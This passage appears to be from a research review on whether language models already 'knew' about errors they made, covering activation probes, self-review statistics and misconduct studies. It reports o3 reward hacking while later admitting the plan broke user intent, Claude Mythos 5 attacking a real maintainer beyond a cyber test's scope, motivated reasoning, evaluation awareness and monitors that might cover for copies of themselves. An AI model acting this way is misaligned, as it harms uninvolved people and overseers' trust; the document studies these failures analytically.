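| Whether the new answer will be right | Wrong answers that Gemma changed | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Before the instruction appeared, the activation at the line break separated the errors Gemma would flag from those it would endorse. The paper also reports a lower AUROC of 0.892, which still indicates a clear separation.

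However, the probe was trained to predict Gemma's verdict, and its score tracked the strength of that verdict (a correlation of 0.91) much more closely than whether the answer was right (0.46). Most wrong answers received an early verdict of "correct". The signal is therefore poor evidence that Gemma had internally detected the errors it endorsed. Some doubt was still detectable in the activations. Among the wrong answers Gemma endorsed, activations at the line break predicted which ones it would change anyway with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the other measures.

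To test whether Gemma uses this signal, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages taken from other trials. This almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored one activation at a time:

| Activation restored | Best layer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.09 |
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 |
| Line break after the answer | 30 | 0.89 |
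| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 |
| Answer left intact | – | 1.17 |

Restoring the line break recovered about 74% of the lost sensitivity. Restoring the first or ninth token after the line break recovered none, even though probes could predict the verdict from either one.

Removing the line break's activation from a normal run had almost no effect, so Gemma doesn't depend on it. Removing the last answer token's activation did severe damage in the early and middle layers. At layer 27, where that damage was easing, sensitivity was 0.82 with only the answer token's activation removed and 0.31 with both removed. The evaluation seems to be stored in both places in Gemma, and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

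### What the timing does and doesn't establish

The researchers recorded these activations while Gemma was reading the verification prompt, which already contained the finished answer. The signal appeared after Gemma had finished writing the answer but before it read the instruction to verify. One caption in the paper places the signal "during the answer phase", which goes beyond what they measured.

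The difference might not matter, because a model processes text it has just written the same way as any other input. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, relied on this. But the activations are the same only if all the preceding text is identical. In the later study, the first prompt opened with instructions about how to answer and how to rate confidence, and the verification prompt left them out.

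The earlier study gives more evidence about when the evaluation forms. The researchers steered Gemma's activations toward high or low confidence at different tokens. Steering at the last token of the answer or at the line break changed the stated confidence, but steering at the first token of the answer or the token just before it did not. Patching and ablation at the token just before the answer also had no effect. A probe at that token explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence, while one at the line break explained about 75%.

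The model therefore seems to form its evaluation as it completes the answer. The answers were only a few tokens long, so the result doesn't show how early a model might evaluate a faulty step in a long solution.

Gemma also seems to store the evaluation and read it back later. When the researchers blocked the prompt's last token from drawing directly on the question and answer, about 10% of confidence ratings changed, no more than in a control. With a shorter prompt, blocking that token's access to the line break changed about 21% of ratings. A confidence rating given on request can therefore draw on something the model computed before the request.

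### Fixable errors and other people's answers

The probe's AUROC of 0.614 for fixable errors is weak. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was slightly better, at 0.679.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake, but it might instead reflect how well the model knows the topic. To test this, they sampled 20 answers to each question to estimate how reliably Gemma could answer it, and found that the probe still added information. In that test, however, the other measures already predicted whether the second answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.915. The same measures reached only 0.475 on changed wrong answers, so the test must have included many easier cases.

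A further experiment used 1,929 of the questions and replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o, labeled "The candidate's answer" in the prompt.

| Answer shown to Gemma | Wrong answers endorsed | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 | +1.14 |
| Plausible but wrong | 31% | 2.57 | +0.78 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | +0.33 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | +0.14 |

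One passage in the paper attributes the drop from 59% to 31% to how hard the answers are to judge, and another attributes it to Gemma's leniency toward its own work. The first explanation fits the rest of the table better, because Gemma wrote none of the answers in the last three rows, yet its endorsement rate kept falling as they became more obviously wrong.

The selection effect also matters here, because Gemma's own mistakes fall on questions it couldn't answer, while GPT-4o's wrong answers include many questions Gemma had answered correctly. When Gemma changed one of GPT-4o's answers, the replacement was right 83% to 89% of the time, compared with about a third when it changed one of its own errors. Showing Gemma the same wrong answers under both labels would separate the effect of the label from the difficulty of the question.

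### Signals in reasoning before the answer

Evaluating a reasoning model's work could be useful long before it reaches a final answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of six open-weight models into segments, each ending in an intermediate answer. Probes trained on activations at the end of each segment generally separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs above 0.7, and above 0.9 for one model on competition maths.

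For one model, they also trained probes on activations from earlier in each stretch. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through, about 74% shortly before the end and 79% at the end. Some information about correctness is therefore present before the answer appears, but it needn't come from the model checking its reasoning. The probe compares answers to different problems, so information about how hard each problem is would also improve its accuracy. Probes also transferred unevenly between subjects. For the same model, a probe trained on grade-school maths had an AUROC of only 0.56 on logic puzzles, while one trained on those puzzles had 0.67.

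Zhang and colleagues stopped the models' reasoning once a probe predicted that an intermediate answer was correct, which cut token use by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. The result shows that an outside program can use it to decide when to stop better than the model does, but the model may still make some use of it.

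Comparing two answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* with Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it synthetic logic questions and trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only cases where the model hadn't yet stated an answer.

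On the first set of questions, the probe predicted whether the model's answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. A second set of 1,164 questions tested whether difficulty could explain the probe's success. Token probabilities combined with simple facts about each question, such as the length of the proof it needed, reached 0.681, and the activations alone reached 0.683. Adding the activations to the token probabilities and question facts raised the AUROC by 0.053, to 0.734. The 95% confidence interval for that gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the activations may have added nothing.

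The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, each made up of a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The token probabilities and question features did so in 52%. So something in the first 48 tokens differed between attempts that would succeed and those that would fail.

That difference may be haste. In most pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer first, and the probe did well only on those pairs. A simple classifier given only the words of the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so the information was also visible in the text. The same-question result was inconclusive on grade-school maths and on a related model. Kirin found no evidence that the model uses the signal, and steering along probe-derived directions did not improve its answers.

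### Recognising inserted text

Experiments with injected errors also raise the question of whether a model's internal state reflects that the model didn't write the error. *Emergent Introspective Awareness* tested this with single words. The experimenter asked Claude models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, the experimenter asked whether they had meant to say it, and the models typically called it an accident.

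The experimenter then added an internal representation of "bread" to the model's activations before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. Adding the same representation after the word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concludes from this that the model uses its earlier activations to judge whether it meant to say something. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but the paper describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

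A model may make this comparison only when someone asks. G. and Lindsey could reverse Llama's verdict on the prefill even when they replaced its stored results for the question just before it gave that verdict. An inserted opening can affect a model even when nobody asks about it, because text that departs from the model's plan makes its next tokens less predictable. The model may therefore behave differently after an injected error than after its own mistake, whether or not it reports the insertion.

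Rejecting inserted text is also different from recognising it as inserted. Wang and colleagues prefilled Claude Opus 4.5's answers with arguments for options it normally rejected. In 28% of trials, it went along with the inserted preference but said, when asked, that the text wasn't its own. In 12%, it returned to its usual choice but didn't identify the insertion. Style differences mainly affected whether models identified inserted text, while conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they went along with it. A model that corrects an inserted error may therefore be returning to its usual answer without recognising that someone else wrote the error.

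Asking a model whether it wrote an error is an unreliable test too. In coding tasks, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own when it had succeeded than when it had failed. A model may therefore disown a mistake because the work failed, regardless of who wrote it. Imitating the tested model's style can make injected errors less conspicuous, and it reduced detection in the same study, but they would still not be errors the model had been about to make.

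## What a later correct verdict shows about earlier knowledge

Few studies of models' mistakes record activations. The evidence that a model knew better is more often a verdict it gave later, when someone showed it the error again or asked about it. Tsui writes that if a model corrects an error in the user's turn but not in its own, "knowledge deficiency is ruled out".

The argument has four steps:

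1. A model leaves an error standing in its own output.
2. The same model rejects the identical error when it appears in a user's message or a new session.
3. Neither the weights nor the error changed in between.
4. So the model had the knowledge to reject the error at the time.

The first three steps can be true while the fourth is false or trivial, depending on what "had the knowledge" means. A model's output depends on its context as well as its weights, and the context did change. A person might write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, then say Canberra when asked an hour later. In one sense they knew the capital all along, but in another they didn't, because Canberra never came to mind while they were writing.

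### Four things "it knew" can mean

For a language model, the everyday word covers at least four different conclusions:

| Conclusion | What it claims | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | The weights can produce the right verdict in some context | Correct verdicts on the same error anywhere, with right answers included to count false rejections |
| Reachable | The model could have reached the right verdict from the context it had at that moment | Repeated continuations from that point, or a small change there, such as adding "Wait" |
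| Represented | The model's internal state marked the error at that moment | Activations recorded during the act, or reasoning written at the time |
| Influential | That representation affected what the model did | Removing or changing the representation and watching the behaviour |

Tsui's comparison of the user's and the model's turns supports the claim that models can correct these errors. His experiment with "Wait" is stronger evidence because it leaves the error in the model's turn and changes nothing before it. The model could therefore reach the right verdict just after the error, though only with a word that hints at a mistake. Steering along the role direction also made models correct more errors from the same text. But that direction distinguishes the model's turn from the user's, not right from wrong, so the result doesn't show that the activations contained a sign of the error.

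A correct verdict after an error doesn't show whether the model could have avoided the error. Testing that requires cutting the text off before the first wrong step and having the model continue from there many times, much as Tyen and colleagues did with PaLM 2. If many of the continuations take the right step, the model could have taken it originally, and the error was partly due to chance.

The best evidence of representation comes from Kumaran and colleagues, who predicted from Gemma's activations just after an answer which errors it would later flag. They also showed that restoring those activations could restore Gemma's ability to judge a damaged answer. The signal therefore influenced the verdict, but it came too late to affect the wrong answer, which Gemma had already finished writing.

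Conclusions further down the table are more demanding, but a later one doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, the small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied represented the correct sum too late for their own check to use it, so they usually couldn't give the right verdict even though the knowledge was present.

### What else could produce the later verdict

A later verdict often follows a question, and the question can prompt a check that the model wouldn't otherwise have made. This explanation is weaker for short factual answers in Gemma, because the early signal appeared before the instruction to verify. But for most of Gemma's wrong answers, that signal already pointed to a verdict of "correct", so it doesn't show that Gemma knew those answers were wrong.

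The second look also involves more computation, because a model does a fixed amount of work for each token. A 500-token reply can therefore reach results that no single step of the first answer contained. Chance in sampling can also produce a better second answer, unless the software always picks the most probable token. Kumaran and colleagues generated Gemma's first answers that way, and argue that an improved second answer therefore can't come from resampling. It can still come from the extra tokens, in which case the model was capable of the right verdict but had not yet worked it out.

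A finished answer also gives the model more to judge than an unfinished one. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 is hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. A model that answers 83 and 96, instead of the correct 83 and 97, can multiply its two numbers, get 7,968 and reject the answer, but it couldn't have seen the mistake before choosing both numbers. The recognition that Kumaran and colleagues describe also needs a complete answer, so it can't have been available when the model began answering.

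All these explanations are compatible with a model that can recognize the error. They weaken the inference that the model already represented the error when it made it, because each describes a way for the correct verdict to form afterward. Changing the label on the text raises a more basic doubt. If the new label makes a model reject more text whether or not it is correct, some of its "correct" verdicts don't reflect any knowledge of the error.

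### How many catches are left after false rejections

Tanveer's counts show how large this effect can be. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reviewed its own maths answers in a fresh context, it rejected 41 of the 48 wrong ones. The four-step argument would imply that it had the knowledge to reject 85% of its errors. But it also rejected 18 of its 52 right answers, which it can't have known to be wrong.

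The rejections of right answers give an estimate of how often Gemini rejects an answer for reasons other than the answer being wrong. Applying that rate to the wrong answers shows how many rejections to expect without any detection:

excess rejections = wrong answers rejected − (number of wrong answers × false rejection rate)

For Gemini, that is 41 − (48 × 18/52) ≈ 24. The same calculation for gpt-oss-20b, which reviewed the same answers, changes the comparison between the two:

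| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Expected from the false rejection rate | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41 | 16.6 | 24.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 0.9 | 26.1 |

Gemini's lead of 14 catches disappears. About half of its errors (51%) still count as evidence that it could tell wrong from right, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 34% to 67%, because there are so few problems.

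The excess counts only the rejections that depended on the answer being wrong. Gemini may have noticed more errors than that, since it would have rejected some of the ones it noticed anyway. Suppose it noticed a share p of the errors and rejected everything else at the false rejection rate F. The share of wrong answers it rejected, H, would then be

H = p + (1 − p) × F

With H = 0.854 and F = 0.346, p is 0.78, or about 37 of the 48 errors. So the estimate is between 24 and 37, depending on what "catching" an error means, which is below 41.

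Both estimates may still be too high. Gemini answered each problem once, so its right and wrong answers are to different problems. The wrong ones were probably to harder problems, where the working may also look less convincing. A reviewer that rejected answers just because the problems were hard would reject more wrong answers than right ones without finding any mistakes. Ruling this out requires comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem.

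Rejecting a wrong answer also takes less knowledge than correcting it. After rejecting its 41 wrong answers, Gemini corrected 9, replaced 23 with different wrong answers, and left 9 unchanged.

The models Tsui tested caught a small share of their own errors when those errors appeared in the user's turn. The same doubt applies to these catches, because Tsui does not report how often the models rejected correct answers.

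### Silence and lenient ratings

A model's failure to mention an error also doesn't reliably show that it missed the error. Many of the models in *The Self-Correction Illusion* worked out the right answer without mentioning the false step in their reasoning. Anyone who looked only for an explicit objection would have concluded that they had missed it.

A lenient self-rating is similarly weak evidence of concealment. To conceal a risk, a model would have to represent the action as risky while rating it, then understate the risk to serve an aim that an honest rating would hinder. Khullar and colleagues measured ratings, which can't establish that a model did either. They discuss a related worry, scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A scheming monitor might decline to report an action because it recognised that a copy of itself had taken it. Khullar and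 colleagues think self-attribution bias is unlikely to have the same causes as scheming, though it can also let a bad action through.

Their own results suggest that the bias is more an effect of context than a policy of self-protection. The bias appeared when the patch was in the model's own turn, but telling a model outright that it had written a patch barely changed its rating. A model deliberately protecting its own work should have used that information, unless it disbelieved the label.

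### Asking o3 about its own shortcuts

The same argument now appears in discussions of misconduct, where the stakes are higher. If a model breaks its instructions and later says, when asked, that the act was wrong, the natural reading is that it already knew this when it acted.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported such a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. After OpenAI's o3 produced a plan to do this, METR asked it whether the plan would "adhere to the user's intention in this task". It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. METR concluded that on many tasks o3 seems perfectly aware that it is cheating.

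This is better evidence than a verdict on somebody else's work because the plan was still in the conversation as o3's own. The answer therefore can't be explained by a label attributing the plan to someone else, and self-attribution bias would have pushed o3 toward approval. However, all ten answers concern one plan, so they show that o3's verdict on that plan was stable, not how often it would condemn its shortcuts. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its reward hacking matched the user's intentions, so it didn't answer "no" to everything. Calculating its false rejection rate would still require its answers about honest solutions.

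The question also came after the plan was complete. o3 could then read the whole plan, and the prompt raised the issue of the user's intention, so o3 could have first arrived at its "no" at that point.

METR's other experiments give more evidence about the information o3 had beforehand. METR added different instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to reward hack in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists do research with real-world consequences, o3 planned to reward hack in 14 of 20 runs. Missing information about the user's wishes can't explain those runs, because the prompt supplied it. METR cautions that even this scenario was contrived, and that o3 could probably tell.

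o3's reasoning during the act also gives some evidence of what it knew. METR built a classifier to find reward hacking in reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 past queries to o3. In the flagged cases that METR read, the reasoning closely matched the strategies o3 described in its output. So in those cases, o3 represented what its shortcut did while taking it. This doesn't show that o3 also represented the shortcut as something the user would reject, and its later "no" isn't a record of whether it did so at the time.

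### The July 2026 incident

A more serious case led to a more careful experiment. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model attacked a real software maintainer who had no part in the exercise, and described the people it targeted as simulated. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that no real-world harm resulted.

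In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools to study the model's judgment. They took the agent's summary of its earlier work from just before a key step in the attack and edited it in up to 16 ways to indicate that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. From each edited summary, they either let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

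With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued attacking or preparing to attack in every run. Yet after about four edits, it was more likely than not to say, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. Of the other six models in the main comparison, five also often continued in situations where they said that attacking would cause real harm, while Claude Opus 5.5 never continued.

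One copy of the model carried out the attack. Another copy started from the same summary and condemned the attack when asked a single question. This is strong evidence that the model could have reached the right verdict from that summary. Because different copies acted and answered, the result shows a mismatch between how the model tends to answer and how it tends to act. It does not show that any single run condemned the attack and then carried it out.

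A later correct verdict is also weaker evidence about the original incident than it first appears. The agent's own summary contained none of the 16 edits, and it described real people as "personas", wording that Järviniemi and colleagues made neutral in all their experiments. With fewer than about four edits, Mythos 5 usually failed to give the right verdict even when asked, so there is little basis for inferring from a later verdict what the agent knew during the incident. Some of the edits also stated the conclusion outright, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, so a model could answer correctly by repeating them.

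The wording of the question also affects the result. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, a clear gap between answers and conduct remained only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. For Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was slight at most. A model may cautiously answer "yes" to a question about harm whether or not it believes the target is real. Testing models on scenarios in which the target really is part of the exercise would show how often this happens, just as testing them on correct answers shows how often they wrongly reject them.

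In a further edit, Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling Mythos 5 not to attack, and it continued in 3 of 25 runs instead of all 25. This shows that it was able to act on the summary. Statements that the target was real and out of scope changed its answers but not its conduct, while a direct prohibition usually changed its conduct as well.

The models' reasoning during the attack is mixed evidence of what they knew at the time. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In some of these, the model dropped a plan against one target after such reasoning but later attacked the maintainer. In those runs, the model had considered the possibility of harm, and this may have influenced part of what it did. The remaining runs contained no such reasoning, though the model may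 have recognized the harm without writing about it.

In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the task was for, it named alignment as at least part of the purpose in 45% of its answers. The two percentages don't show whether the question prompted the thought or Mythos 5 had already had it without writing it down.

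Later answers weren't always better. In the 25 runs with all 16 edits, Järviniemi and colleagues questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the change. Claude Opus 5 judged that the tool results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the runs, evidence for one in 1, and neutral in 6. A verdict collected at the end could therefore understate what the model would have said at the start.

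Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons toward whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid justification in the models' answers, such as treating a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI. All the invalid justifications they observed favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, and Mythos 5 gave them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability alone is unlikely to be the cause. They acknowledge that their evidence about how training led to this is indirect.

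A tendency to stay consistent with earlier text could produce some of the same pattern. The edited summary still described a half-finished attack and listed next steps, so a model that resumed the attack would be continuing a plan, much as Tsui's models continued from a false step. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, Mythos 5 may have acted on a false belief it had reached through poor reasoning, rather than against a belief it held.

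### Wrong sums and broken instructions

The same reasoning applies to an arithmetic slip and a breach of instructions. In both cases, a correct verdict in one context shows what the model can do in that context, and further evidence has to connect that ability to the moment when the model acted. Both also need comparison cases, such as correct sums for the first and permitted actions for the second, to show that the model doesn't object to everything.

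Judging conduct requires different knowledge from checking arithmetic. A wrong sum is wrong in any situation, but an attack on a maintainer breaks the rules only if certain facts hold, such as that the person is real, and if there is a limit on what the model may do. A model can know the rule but be mistaken about the facts, as Mythos 5's stated reasoning often suggested. A model's knowledge of arithmetic is in its weights, while the scope of a task is usually in the prompt, where an experimenter can add or remove it. This makes it easier to show that the model could have reached a correct verdict on its conduct.

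The two cases also differ in whether anything rewards ignoring the right verdict. Nothing in a maths problem rewards leaving 1 + 1 = 3 in place, so we would normally expect a model that represented the error strongly to fix it. But a forbidden shortcut may look like the only way to finish a task, so a model could represent it as forbidden and take it anyway. Better detection wouldn't help in that case, and the remedy would have to address what the model pursues.

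The attack's duration also matters. A slip can last only one token, but the attack in these tests lasted many turns, and the model had a chance to reconsider at each one. "At that moment" therefore refers to a long period in which the model's answers could change, as Mythos 5's did.

### An experiment on task-time knowledge

An experiment to find out what knowledge a model had available when it made an error should start with the model's own errors. The model could answer each question 20 times with some randomness, and the researchers would keep the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each error would then have a matching right answer to the same question. This removes differences in difficulty, but it leaves out questions the model always gets wrong, where missing knowledge is the most likely explanation.

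Each answer would then appear in four arrangements, in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and with or without the original conversation. All four would use the same wording to request a verdict. Measuring sensitivity separately from response bias would show whether moving an answer to the user's turn improved the model's judgment or only made it object more often. Comparing the arrangements with and without the original conversation would separate the effect of the turn label from that of the history.

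The amount of computation also has to be equal. The model could give its verdict in its first token in one condition and after a fixed number of reasoning tokens in another. Other runs would use the same number of tokens to answer the question again without seeing the earlier answer. If those runs reached the right answer as often as the reviews did, the reviews would be little evidence that the model had recognised its error.

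These comparisons show what the model can do and, with suitable continuations, what it could reach. Finding out whether it represented the error requires activations saved while it was writing, since a later prompt that repeats the answer may change them. Researchers would compare right and wrong attempts at the same question at three points: before the first wrong token, at that token and just after it. They would also have to check that the words written so far don't reveal the same thing, as they did in Kirin's experiment. To test whether the signal affects self-correction, they could remove it as the model writes and count how often the model still retracts an error. A drop in retractions, with no similar loss of ordinary accuracy, would show that the model had been using the signal.

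To test conduct, researchers would compare matched pairs of simulated tasks that differ only in whether the rules permit the target. One copy of the model would do the task without being questioned. At each turn, researchers would branch off another copy and ask it about the task, so that the questions couldn't affect what the first copy did. They would also record the first copy's activations. If these differed between permitted and forbidden targets throughout the task, the model would have represented the difference while acting. If only the questioned copies showed the difference, the correct verdict would more likely have come from the questioning.
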